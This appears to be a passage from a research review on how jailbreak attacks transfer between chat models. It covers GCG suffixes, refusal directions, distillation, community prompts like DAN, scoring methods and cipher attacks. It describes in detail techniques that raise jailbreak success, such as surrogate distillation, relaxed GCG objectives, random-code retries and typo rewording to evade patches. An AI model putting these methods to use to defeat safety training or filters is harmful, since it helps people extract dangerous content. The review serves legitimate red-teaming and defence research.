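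Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to one later part of the text at a time. Blocking it to the last template tokens made nearly every jailbreak fail, while blocking it elsewhere did so only occasionally. When they repeated the test with an agreeable opening already written into the answer, blocking attention to those tokens still stopped over 60% of the attacks for most suffixes, which suggests that this attention does more than get the model to begin with "Sure". They also took 300 pairs of failed and successful attacks on the same request and copied the attention output at the last template tokens from the success into the failure. Most of the failures then became successes.

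They measured the suffix's influence with a dominance score. Let Y be the total vector that attention adds to the last template token in some layer, and let Yₛ be the part of Y that comes from the suffix. Then

dominance = (Yₛ · Y) / ‖Y‖²

The scores of all parts of the prompt add up to 1. If Yₛ points the same way as Y and is 0.9 times as long, the suffix scores 0.9 and the scores of the other parts add up to 0.1. GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other added text, including random characters, formatting instructions and a handwritten jailbreak. In successful attacks, the harmful request contributed very little in the later layers. Presumably the model can still answer the request because the answer's tokens attend to it again.

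Dominance also predicted universality. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between a suffix's average dominance in layer 20 and the share of requests it worked on was 0.55, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The relationship held even when dominance was measured only on attempts that the model refused, so dominance isn't just a by-product of success. Still, the correlation is moderate and leaves much of the difference between suffixes unexplained.

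Changing the amount of attention also changed how often the attacks worked. When Ben-Tov and colleagues rewarded attention to the last template tokens during the search, the average suffix's success rate rose from 11% to 21% of requests on Gemma2, and from 2% to 9% on Llama 3.1 8B. As a defence, they reduced the strongest 1% of the links from the user's text to those tokens to a tenth of their strength. The success rate of a set of attack prompts fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma2, 16% on Qwen2.5 1.5B and 24% on Llama 3.1 8B, while scores on a general knowledge test fell by a point or less. This is a good result for a defence that needs no training, but an attacker who knew about it could optimise new suffixes with the defence switched on.

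In these experiments, Ben-Tov and colleagues ran each suffix on the model they had built it on, so their results explain why a suffix works across requests on one model, but not why it works on another. The same suffix might dominate the last template tokens in Gemma2 but have little effect in Llama, which has a different template and different attention weights. Researchers could test this by measuring a suffix's dominance on a second model and checking whether it predicts success there.

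### The push away from refusal

A second measurement has been tried both within and between models. Earlier researchers had found that many chat models have a "refusal direction", which is the average internal vector for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. Adding this direction to the model's internal vectors makes it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes refusals of harmful ones less likely. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used it to study GCG suffixes on four open models, generating 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests. If a is the vector for the plain request, aₛ the vector with the suffix added, and v the refusal direction, then

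push = a · v − aₛ · v

A large push means the suffix has moved the request far from refusal. Suffixes with a larger push generally worked on more requests, and push was the best predictor overall in the combined analysis. Similarity between a new request and the one the suffix was built for mattered much less. A suffix built for a question about malware is therefore not much more likely to work on other malware questions than on questions about other topics.

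Ball and colleagues found that suffixes built on Llama 3.2 1B, which was harder to break, transferred better to Qwen2.5 3B than Qwen's suffixes did to Llama. Push predicted success from Llama to Qwen, much as it did within Qwen, but too few attacks succeeded from Qwen to Llama to show any pattern. Similarity between the two models can't explain this asymmetry on its own, because it is the same in both directions. The strength of the attack and the resistance of the target must matter too. However, this is a single pair of small models, and Meade and colleagues found no consistent transfer from the more resistant models they attacked.

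Ball and colleagues then rewarded push during the GCG search on Llama 3.2. At the best setting, successful pairs of request and suffix rose from 552 to 855 out of 40,000 (1.4% to 2.1%). Rewards at least a hundred times stronger than the best setting made the attack worse than ordinary GCG. The gain at the best setting supports push as a cause of success within one model, though it is small in absolute terms. The IRIS method is better evidence about transfer, since it also suppresses a refusal signal and its suffixes worked more often on commercial models.

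### Similar models share weaknesses

If two models represent text in similar ways, a prompt that moves one away from refusal might do the same to the other. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, tested this on 20 open models. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 requests, which gave over 10,000 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from each model. A language model judged the resulting two million or so answers. They defined an attack's strength on a model as its average success over the ten answers.

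In a talk on the study, Angell (2026) explained how they measured similarity. They ran about 10,000 harmless prompts through each model and recorded the internal vector at the last token, in a layer somewhere from the middle of the network onwards. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the nearest vectors. Two models are similar if these lists of neighbours overlap:

similarity(A, B) = average over prompts i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / 100

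N_A(i) is the set of prompt i's 100 nearest neighbours in model A. A similarity of 0.28 means that, on average, 28 of a prompt's 100 neighbours are the same in both models. Because the measure compares neighbours instead of the vectors themselves, it works for models whose vectors have different lengths or that split text into tokens differently.

Jailbreaks transferred more often between similar models, and more often when they were strong on the first model. An attack that works on nine answers out of ten presumably has some margin, so it can lose part of its effect on a different model and still succeed. Even a small difference between the models may be enough to stop an attack that barely works. Angell described the correlation with similarity as loose across all 20 models and tighter among those with at least 14 billion parameters. No pair of highly similar models had low transfer.

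This correlation could have other causes. Models from the same family are similar, but they also tend to share training data and safety training, either of which might make them vulnerable to the same attacks. Angell and colleagues therefore deliberately made some models more similar to test the effect of similarity itself.

The preprint *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) describes an experiment using distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. In each of three pairs of models from different families, the student learned from the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. The training data also included 5,120 refusals that the student itself had written, because fine-tuning can otherwise damage a model's safety training. The teacher never answered a harmful request. With Gemma-2 27B as the teacher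 and Qwen2.5 14B as the student, the similarity between the two models rose from 0.28 to 0.42. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. In all three pairs, attacks that were strong on the student then became more likely to work on the teacher.

In the test with the 33 existing strategies, the prompts and the teacher stayed the same during distillation. Distillation changed only which prompts were strong on the student, so the whole increase must come from that. It made a prompt's strength on the student a better predictor of whether the prompt would work on the teacher, but it did not make any of these prompts more dangerous to the teacher. An attacker could still benefit by screening prompts on the student without alerting the company that hosts the teacher.

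The better evidence comes from new attacks. Angell and colleagues ran GCG on each student before and after distillation, then tried the suffixes that worked on the teacher. Suffixes from the distilled students transferred more often. In the talk, Angell described the improvement as marginal for the smallest pair, almost 50% in relative terms for a larger one, and higher still for the largest. Making the surrogate more similar to the target therefore seems to produce attacks that transfer better, at least for these three pairs.

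Distillation can also transfer resistance to attacks. One well-known persona template, which tells the model to play an amoral character, was very effective on Qwen2.5 7B but not on Llama 3.1 8B. After Qwen had learned from Llama's harmless answers, it mostly refused this template too. Angell warned against concluding too much from one template, and said that the student model's safety training breaks down if the refusals are left out of the training data.

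An audience member objected that a Llama model would represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, but would refuse very different requests. I think this is the main difficulty. Angell replied that harmless prompts are a weaker measure of similarity, so finding a correlation with them is a stronger result. That is a fair statistical point, but similarity on harmless prompts still can't be enough for transfer, because the target's safety training can stop an attack even when the two models are otherwise nearly the same.

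Angell and colleagues also found that persona prompts transferred far more often than ciphers, which disguise a request by altering its letters. They suggest that persona prompts use ordinary language, which models have learned to represent in similar ways, whereas a cipher depends on quirks of one model. Ciphers can also fail because the model misreads the request. In Angell's example, the model misread a request with its vowels removed and answered with harmless, useless information. Better models are less likely to misread a cipher, and the attack by Huang, Li and Tang that teaches the model a random code worked well on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Personas might therefore have a smaller advantage over ciphers on frontier models than on the open models Angell and colleagues studied.

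### Attacks on text and attacks on internal vectors

According to Gupta and colleagues, whether an attack transfers depends on where it enters the model. An attack on the input, such as a change to the text, can transfer. An attack that directly changes the model's internal vectors should not transfer unless the original and target models arrange those vectors in nearly the same way.

They prove this for a simple case. Suppose a network turns an input x into an internal vector φ(x) and outputs w · φ(x). A second network computes exactly the same output, but with its internal vectors rotated by a matrix Q. Any change to x has the same effect on both networks, because they give the same output for every input. Now add a vector δ to the internal vector instead. The output changes by

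w · δ on the first network, and w · (Qδ) on the second

If the rotation is random, the second change is as likely to go the wrong way as the right way. Even for the best δ, the second change averages about √(2/(πH)) of the size of the first, where H is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, a common size for a small language model, that is about 1%.

Their experimental results mostly match the proof. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Changes to the pixels fooled the other classifiers about as often as the one they were optimised on, but changes to the internal layers rarely did. For language models, they used soft prompts, which are vectors the attacker feeds directly into the model in place of words. Soft prompts could jailbreak the model they were optimised on but had almost no effect on independently developed models.

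Soft prompts did transfer between 13 versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which Gupta and colleagues made by fine-tuning the model on three datasets. For every pair of versions, the average cosine similarity between their internal vectors was above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point the same way.

*One Leak Away* (2025) reports that, for models fine-tuned from Llama2-7B-Chat, a predictor using the original model's internal vectors was about 75% accurate at identifying which jailbreaks would transfer to a fine-tuned version not used to train it. If a company builds a product by fine-tuning an open model, an attacker with the original weights can therefore often tell in advance which attacks will work on the product. The failed transfer between the two sizes of Llama 2 Chat suggests that having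 a different model from the same family helps an attacker much less.

The same idea might explain why optimised images transfer so badly. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the work, notes that a vision-language model uses a component called a projector to convert an image into vectors for the language model. Each model has its own projector, so the same image can produce unrelated vectors in two models. When Gupta and colleagues skipped the projector and optimised the vectors directly, the attacks transferred. UltraBreak's partial success suggests that a more robust image can partly overcome this problem, though its reworded text also helped.

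GCG is harder to classify. A GCG suffix is text, so it counts as an attack on the input, but the search chooses its tokens using the gradients of one particular model. The proof guarantees transfer only between networks that compute the same function, which two real chat models never do, so for GCG it shows only that transfer is possible. Models from different developers also often split the same string into different tokens, so the suffix does not reach every model in the same form.

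Gupta and colleagues optimised GCG suffixes on vision-language models without using any images. The suffixes' success in their tests ranged from 0 to 100%, so neither being text nor being optimised with gradients is enough to determine whether an attack transfers. Transfer seemed stronger when the new model was built on the same underlying language model as the one used for optimisation. Whether a suffix transfers probably depends on whether the search found something that many models respond to or a quirk of the model it was optimised on.

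Gupta and colleagues' comparison between soft prompts and GCG is also fairly loose, because they ran the soft prompts themselves but took the GCG results for language models from Zou and colleagues, who attacked different models. They acknowledge that their soft prompts were unstable across runs, which limits what they can conclude about language models.

### Needless constraints in GCG's objective

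If the search often settles on quirks of the surrogate, overfitting is a likely reason. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) argues that optimised sequences work by overfitting the surrogate's parameters, and so have limited effect on other models. *Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) more specifically traces much of the poor transfer to two unnecessary constraints in GCG's objective.

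GCG's target is a fixed agreeable sentence, but a jailbroken model might naturally begin another way, such as by going straight into the instructions. GCG penalises such an answer even though it is just as harmful. Yang and colleagues call this the response pattern constraint. They also describe a token tail constraint, which is that GCG scores every token of the target sentence, including formatting near the end that makes no difference to the harm. Llama 3 and Gemma, for example, tend to put a heading like "Step 1" in bold, while Llama 2 leaves it plain. A search that optimises for one model's formatting may miss prompts that would work on several models.

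Yang and colleagues relaxed both constraints and optimised universal prompts on Llama 3 8B. They tested the prompts on 200 requests and averaged the results over three runs. The table shows the success rates on models not used in the search.

| Target model | GCG | Both constraints relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 17.8% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 31.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8% | 72.2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 24.0% | 58.8% |
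| Llama 2 7B | 2.2% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4 | 5.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 0.3% | 10.7% |
| Mean | 18.4% | 50.3% |

Nearly all of this large improvement came from relaxing the response pattern constraint. Relaxing that constraint alone raised the mean to 44.8%, while relaxing only the token tail constraint lowered it to 14.1%. With Llama 2 as the surrogate, the mean rose from 20.5% to 49.9%, again almost entirely because of the same change.

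I'm tempted to read the table as showing that GCG's failures were mostly a flaw in its objective, but the results allow other explanations.

 

The relaxed objective also made the attack much stronger on Llama 3 itself, raising the success rate from 31.5% to 85.2%. Angell and colleagues found that stronger attacks transfer better, so the gain in transfer might come from strength and not from avoiding features specific to Llama 3. The fix also adds ordinary readable wording to the prompt, which could help on other models even without a better search. Three of the seven targets still resisted about 80% or more of requests, so a better objective doesn't remove the differences between targets.

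### One mechanism or many?

Most of these experiments concern GCG, and other jailbreaks may work differently. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods and ran them on five open models. They then trained probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal vectors) to predict whether an attack would succeed from the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything.

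When the probes were trained on examples of every attack method, they were right more than 80% of the time on three of the models and at least 70% on the other two, compared with 50% for guessing. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful methods out of the training data in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The exception was Ministral 8B, where accuracy was consistently higher. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt, and that no single mechanism explains them all.

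Changing a model's internal vectors along the features the probes identified could make the model more or less likely to comply, so those features do affect compliance. But a new attack can use a different feature.

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) found evidence that different types of jailbreak work in similar ways. For each type, they computed the average difference between a model's internal vectors with and without the jailbreak. Subtracting the difference vector for one type also made other, quite different types less effective. Their Alignment Forum summary, *Jailbreak steering generalization*, reports this for a wide range of jailbreaks on four open models, including two versions of Vicuna. Effective jailbreaks also noticeably weakened the model's internal signal that a prompt is harmful, which could be the common mechanism.

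The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Attacks could weaken the same harm signal in different ways. A probe trained on some of these ways might then miss a new one, while restoring the signal would still help against all of them. Alternatively, the subtraction may simply make the model more cautious, whatever the attack did. Angell, whose study emphasises what models share, thinks persona attacks may work through a different mechanism from GCG. If so, there is no reason to expect the two to transfer equally well, and a result about GCG suffixes is weak evidence about handwritten templates.

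### What providers change

The explanations so far concern the attack and the way models represent text. A provider also has at least four ways to stop an attack that would otherwise transfer.

Preference training, which Meade and colleagues linked to resistance against GCG, can make refusals harder to overcome. The provider can also train the model on known attacks. Angell described one such approach, still in development, in which a model learns to respond to a disguised request as it would to the plain one. This could stop a well-known template but not a new rewording. Some models reason before they answer, so they may work out what a disguised request is for. The provider can also add filters, which usually have their own weights, so an attack that suppresses refusal in the chat model may not affect them. Angell and colleagues favour filters because an attacker who distils a model can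 learn about safeguards trained into its weights more easily than about a classifier outside it.

Somebody who can see only the final answer can't tell these causes apart. Suppose that an attack has to pass an input filter, then get the chat model to comply, then pass an output filter. Its success rate is

p(success) = p(passes input filter) × p(model complies) × p(passes output filter)

where each probability assumes that the attack passed the earlier steps. A success rate of 5% could mean that the input filter blocks 95% of the prompts and everything else lets them through. It could equally mean that both filters miss everything and the model refuses 95% of the time, or that each step lets through about 37%. The middle term also combines several causes. The model might refuse because the suffix overfitted the surrogate, because preference training was thorough, because the provider trained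 on that very attack, or because the model reasoned its way to a refusal.

Testers can partly narrow down why an attack failed. They can add the suffix to a harmless question, and if the system blocks that too, the suffix is probably triggering a filter. If a reworded version of a public template works where the original fails, training or filtering aimed at the original text is a likely cause, though the new wording may simply be a better attack. Where the provider allows it, testers can run the same prompt with reasoning switched off to see whether reasoning affects the result. Some systems also announce a block, as Claude Fable 5 does for cybersecurity requests. The provider can check its logs to see which layer stopped the attack.

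Angell said in the talk that GCG attacks don't work very well on most current models, which still refuse. Any of these causes could explain the refusals. Without access to the target's internals or the provider's logs, researchers can't treat a failed suffix as evidence that the target represents text differently from the surrogate, and the failure doesn't show that the target would resist an attack built for it.

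## Fixed templates compared with prompts found by the jailbreaking community

Most people who jailbreak chat models write a prompt in ordinary language, try it in the chat window, and post it online if it works. They don't use gradients or surrogate models. Anyone can copy a posted prompt, but the provider can also read it and block it.

### How community prompts spread

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared during ChatGPT's first year, from December 2022 to December 2023, on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in two open datasets. Users had labelled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks.

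Amateurs wrote most of the community's jailbreak prompts. Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 79% shared only one. Another 28 core accounts kept revising their prompts for more than 100 days. The most active account posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

People copy and reword prompts that work, so the prompts form families. Shen and colleagues grouped prompts with similar text and found 131 families, only eleven of which had nine or more members. The oldest and most widespread of these derives from DAN ("do anything now"), a prompt that tells ChatGPT to play a character with no rules. Other families use a fake developer mode or a fictional setting. The eleven large families circulated for 208 days on average, compared with 42 days for the smaller ones.

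New prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites about 23 days later. Some Discord users slowed this spread by asking others not to post prompts in public, where the provider might notice them. One family of prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit.

Many of the prompts that users call jailbreaks only work for one purpose. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) used keywords and manual reading to sort 2,674 distinct entries labelled as jailbreaks in the dataset behind Shen and colleagues' study (a larger set than the 1,405 prompts the study analyses). They found 866 universal templates, which could take any request, and 72 more that already had a request filled in, together 35% of the entries. Another 1,036 were mostly long role-playing scenarios for getting explicit content, with no place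 for a different request. These categories describe the prompts' form, not their success rate.

### Success rates in 2023

Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the eleven large families. They combined each of these 55 prompts with 390 questions and asked every question five times, which gave 1,950 responses per prompt on each model. They counted a response as a success if it answered the question. The table shows the success rates, all for models that their developers have long since replaced.

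| Model | Plain questions | Average of 55 prompts | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |

The rates for plain questions are high because the list includes topics the models often discussed, such as financial advice and political lobbying. GPT-3.5 answered 97% of the lobbying questions without a jailbreak but only 90% with one, since some prompts had the model play a character with no interest in lobbying. The prompts had a much larger effect on questions the model normally refused, such as those about illegal activity, where GPT-3.5's answer rate rose from 5% to 52%.

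The average prompt raised the attack success rate by 27 points on GPT-3.5 but by less than 3 on Google's PaLM 2, because people had written most of these prompts for ChatGPT. On FlowGPT, a website where users specify the target model, 90% of jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5. The best prompts transferred well, and five succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Even in 2023, no single family of prompts was best on every model. The top prompt on PaLM 2 came from the developer-mode family, while the top prompts on GPT-4, Dolly and Vicuna came from a family that tells the model to swear in every sentence. So the last column of the table shows what an attacker could achieve by choosing a prompt for each model after seeing all the results. With 1,950 answers per prompt, luck can't have inflated those figures much.

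### How OpenAI patched them

Shen and colleagues also ran the prompts on three dated releases of GPT-3.5. They tested 129 prompts from smaller families as well as the 55 from large ones.

| Release | Plain questions | Large families, average | Large families, best | Small families, average | Small families, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
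| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

In November the average prompt from a large family did far worse than no jailbreak prompt. Shen and colleagues then put harmless questions into the prompts that had stopped working, and the model refused to answer what 1 + 1 is, so it was evidently reacting to the template and not to the request. They suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts, which seems the most likely explanation.

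Rewording the prompts partly defeated the safeguard, as expected if it detected particular wording. Adding typos to 10% of the words raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. The average prompt recovered much less, and none of the six rewording methods raised its rate above 38.8%, still below the rate for plain questions. Either the safeguard detected more than exact wording, or the model had also become harder to jailbreak.

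The less popular prompts remained slightly more effective. Three from small families still had success rates above 80% in November, and two of those came from Discord. This fits with the Discord users' habit of keeping prompts off public sites, though three prompts are too few to show that secrecy was the reason.

Shen and colleagues say that the earliest of their five best prompts stayed online for over 240 days, but it may have stopped working sooner. The three releases only roughly show how long a prompt worked. For example, a prompt from February 2023 that still worked on the June release but failed on the November one would have lasted between four and nine months on the newest GPT-3.5. The averages don't show how long prompts lasted either, because some of the prompts date from late 2023, after OpenAI released the earlier versions.

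Providers can also keep a filter up to date instead of retraining the chat model. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. When they retrained the detector every week on its own labels, it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary prompts. They conclude that universal jailbreaks change slowly enough for a filter to keep up.

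That conclusion may be too optimistic. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks in the test came from 76 templates on the site JailbreakChat. Piet and colleagues sampled these templates according to users' votes and filled them with different requests. A detector should easily recognise a template it has seen before. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector and weren't trying to evade it.

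Their second detector tests for universality, the property that makes a template useful to attackers. When a prompt draws a harmful answer, the detector swaps the request for ten others and checks whether the template draws harmful answers to those too. It missed more of the familiar jailbreaks (4.1%) but was better at catching new kinds, including GCG suffixes.

### What stricter scoring does to public jailbreaks

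Some of the reported success of public jailbreaks comes from lenient scoring. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) began *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* by trying to reproduce an earlier claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. The answers they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent, and a supposed set of bomb-making instructions contained nothing usable.

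They built a benchmark of 313 requests that the major models refuse and that have checkable answers. A language model scores each answer from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. "Specific" and "convincing" each run from 0 to 1. An answer that is neither specific nor convincing therefore scores 0, the same as a refusal.

Souly and colleagues checked this grader and seven others by paying five people to rate 1,361 answers to requests wrapped in 17 jailbreaks, some of which came from social media and JailbreakChat. The table compares five of the graders with the median human rating. The first column of figures shows each grader's average error on the 0 to 1 scale, and the second shows the correlation between its ranking of the jailbreaks and the human ranking, measured on GPT-3.5.

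| Grader | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 Judge | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| PAIR's judge | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 | 0.85 |

Searching for refusal phrases overstated success by almost half the scale and tended to rank worse jailbreaks above better ones. The size of the error depends on the sample. Few of the jailbreaks worked on the three safety-trained models, which left plenty of room to overstate success. Souly and colleagues added a fourth model without safety training to get enough harmful answers.

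They then scored 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. On GPT-4o, only two averaged above 0.5, and most scored well below the rates reported in the papers that introduced them. The most effective methods used a second model to rewrite each request, so they weren't fixed templates. Results varied widely between models. One method scored 0.70 on GPT-3.5, 0.23 on GPT-4o and 0.05 on Llama.

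Shen and colleagues' rates of over 95% could still be right despite these low scores. They required an actual answer, a stricter test than checking for refusals, and they tested earlier models, before the patches. Their question list was the weaker part of the study. Souly and colleagues point out that it includes a question asking whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms", without listing any.

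Trying all 37 methods on each request and keeping the best answer gave average scores of 0.95 to 0.99 on the three models, compared with 0.74 for the best single method on GPT-4o. A collection of mostly weak jailbreaks can therefore still be dangerous, at least when the attacker can recognise the best answer.

Jailbreaks can also make the model less capable. Souly and colleagues ran the same 37 methods on the model without safety training, which had no refusals to overcome. The methods that best stopped refusals in other models tended to make this one's answers worse. This effect has since shrunk. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance under 28 jailbreaks, while the stronger Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% at its maximum thinking effort.

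### A made-up code against Pliny's prompts

In the first version of their paper, from October 2024, Huang and colleagues compared a fixed version of their own attack with prompts by Pliny, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker. Their attack normally draws a new random code for each attempt. For this test they fixed the code, which turned the attack into a template that could take any request. Pliny's prompts could also take any request, but each was written for a particular model. Both attacks got one attempt at each of the 320 HarmBench requests.

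| Model | Fixed code | Pliny's prompt | Difference | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.9% | 50.0% | +0.9 | ±7.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 39.1% | 15.9% | +23.2 | ±6.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 41.8% | 65.9% | −24.1 | ±7.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.3% | 25.0% | +1.3 | ±6.8 |

The last column is not from the paper. It is the usual margin for the difference between two success rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n requests:

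margin = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

The differences on Haiku and Opus are more than three times their margins, so they are almost certainly real. The other two differences are far too small to treat as real.

This formula treats the two sets of requests as separate samples, although both attacks were tested on the same 320. If they mostly succeeded on the same requests, the true margins of error would be narrower, but the small differences could still easily be due to chance. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the code succeeded on 163 requests and Pliny's prompt on 160. Suppose the code succeeded on all of Pliny's 160 and three more. Two equally good attacks that disagreed on only three requests would still have a one in four chance of all three favoring the same attack. For GPT-4o-mini, where the gap is four requests, the chance is one in eight.

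The attacks average nearly the same rate across the four models, 39.5% for the code and 39.2% for Pliny. An attacker who used the better one on each model would average about 46%. None of the eight rates reaches 75%, the threshold that Timm and colleagues set within a single harm domain.

The result doesn't establish that a fixed template does as well as prompts written for each model, because Huang and colleagues don't say whether they used the same code for all four models, and they probably didn't. In the main experiments, the best settings differed by model. The type of code that worked best against Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was harder than the type that worked best against Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, and the best difficulty also differed between Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. A model recognises and refuses the request if the code is too easy, and produces nonsense if it is too hard. If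 Huang and colleagues chose a code for each model, they were comparing two ways of fitting a universal template to a model, and the result shows only that these worked about equally well on average.

Running one code on all four models would settle this. Trying each of Pliny's prompts on the three models it wasn't written for would also settle it, and would show how much fitting a prompt to its model helped. For example, the prompt written for Opus might have done better on Haiku than the one written for Haiku did.

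The margins also account only for the choice of requests. A different code or a different prompt by Pliny could have changed any of these rates by more than the margin. The age of the prompts may matter too, since Pliny's were public and Anthropic and OpenAI had a chance to train against them or block them, whereas the code was new. That might explain why Pliny's prompts did poorly on Haiku, but it wouldn't explain why they did well on Opus.

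Community prompts are also much more convenient than the code attack. Those in Shen and colleagues' collection average 555 tokens and can be pasted straight into the chat window. The code attack needs 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of instructions and worked examples, and the attacker has to decode the answer. Huang and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to correct spelling mistakes in the decoded text. Even if the two attacks succeeded equally often, most casual users would be better off with Pliny's prompt.

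Huang and colleagues left white-box universal attacks out of the comparison, saying that these fail to transfer to the newest models. Their later GCG results support this. However, IRIS reached 73% on HarmBench with GPT-4o-mini, almost three times the rate of either attack in the table, though the judges differed.

The later version drops Pliny's prompts from the main experiments. Its baselines are GCG, two methods in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the request, and eleven published ciphers. Huang and colleagues also no longer call the attack universal in the abstract they published at ICLR in 2025. The four pairs of rates are therefore a small result from an early draft and deserve less weight than the paper's main findings.

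### Twenty codes instead of one

Huang and colleagues reached 86.3% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet by allowing up to 20 random codes per request. The table compares this method with the single fixed code.

| Model | One fixed code | Several random codes | Codes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.9% | 86.3% | 20 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 39.1% | 82.1% | 20 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 41.8% | 78.1% | 20 |
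| GPT-4o-mini | 26.3% | 64.1% | 36 |

On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the 35-point gap amounts to about 113 more requests and measures the benefit of retrying with a new code. Resending the same text would have added little, because Huang and colleagues set the models' randomness as low as possible. No single template reached 86.3%, since different requests could succeed with different codes. The gap is unrelated to the difference between fixed and model-specific prompts. Pliny's prompts had only one attempt at each request, and twenty variations on them might have gained just as much.

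The fixed code was probably better than most. It succeeded on 50.9% of requests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a typical random code must have succeeded on less than 43.2%, since repeated tries more than doubled the single-try rate. The gain from twenty tries over a typical code is therefore larger than the table shows.

Extra tries help less after the first few because some requests resist nearly every code. According to the automated judge alone, trying six codes broke 81.2% of the requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and trying twenty broke 89.6%, leaving about 33 of the 320 requests unbroken. If every request were equally vulnerable and every try independent, the rate after twenty tries would have been 99.6%.

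The automated judge also counted more attempts as successful than human checkers did, and the gap varied by model. Human checking lowered the success rate by 3 points on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 89.6% to 86.3%, but by 18 points on GPT-4o-mini, from 82.2% to 64.1%. With the automated judge's scores alone, GPT-4o-mini would have looked about as vulnerable as Haiku.

An attacker with a supply of random codes can also get around the kind of patch that stopped DAN, because blocking one code doesn't block the next. A provider could still block the instructions that teach the code, which stay the same. Published ciphers don't provide a similar supply of new codes. Huang and colleagues tried eleven published ciphers on each request and counted the request as broken if any of them worked. This broke 20.9% of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, less than half the share that the fixed code broke in one attempt.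 On Haiku, the eleven ciphers together did about as well as the fixed code.

Huang and colleagues also tested filters that read the whole conversation. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself as the filter, the success rate for six codes fell by only 10 points. A filter based on Haiku stopped nearly every attack but also blocked 96% of harmless requests. These filters were general-purpose models prompted with a description of what to look for, so the results are weak evidence about the specially trained classifiers that guard some frontier models today.

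### Older attacks on a 2026 model

Old public jailbreaks can fail badly on current systems. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) describes a test of several published research attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released after the study's main experiments in May. PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded 3.8% of the time, and an attack called NINJA succeeded 2.5% of the time. These percentages suggest three and two successes out of 80 requests. Two attacks that fill the prompt with hundreds of harmful examples never succeeded.

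Those zeros come from OpenAI's filters, which blocked the long prompts before the model could answer, so they don't show whether the model would have refused. The attacks that scored zero are also researchers' methods, and a short community prompt might fare differently against the same filters. The study's own newer attack was also much less effective on GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still worked on some requests.

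FAR.AI's result on DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows that not every provider blocks old prompts, so an attacker with a collection of them risks little by trying them on each new release.

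## The same prompts replayed across many models

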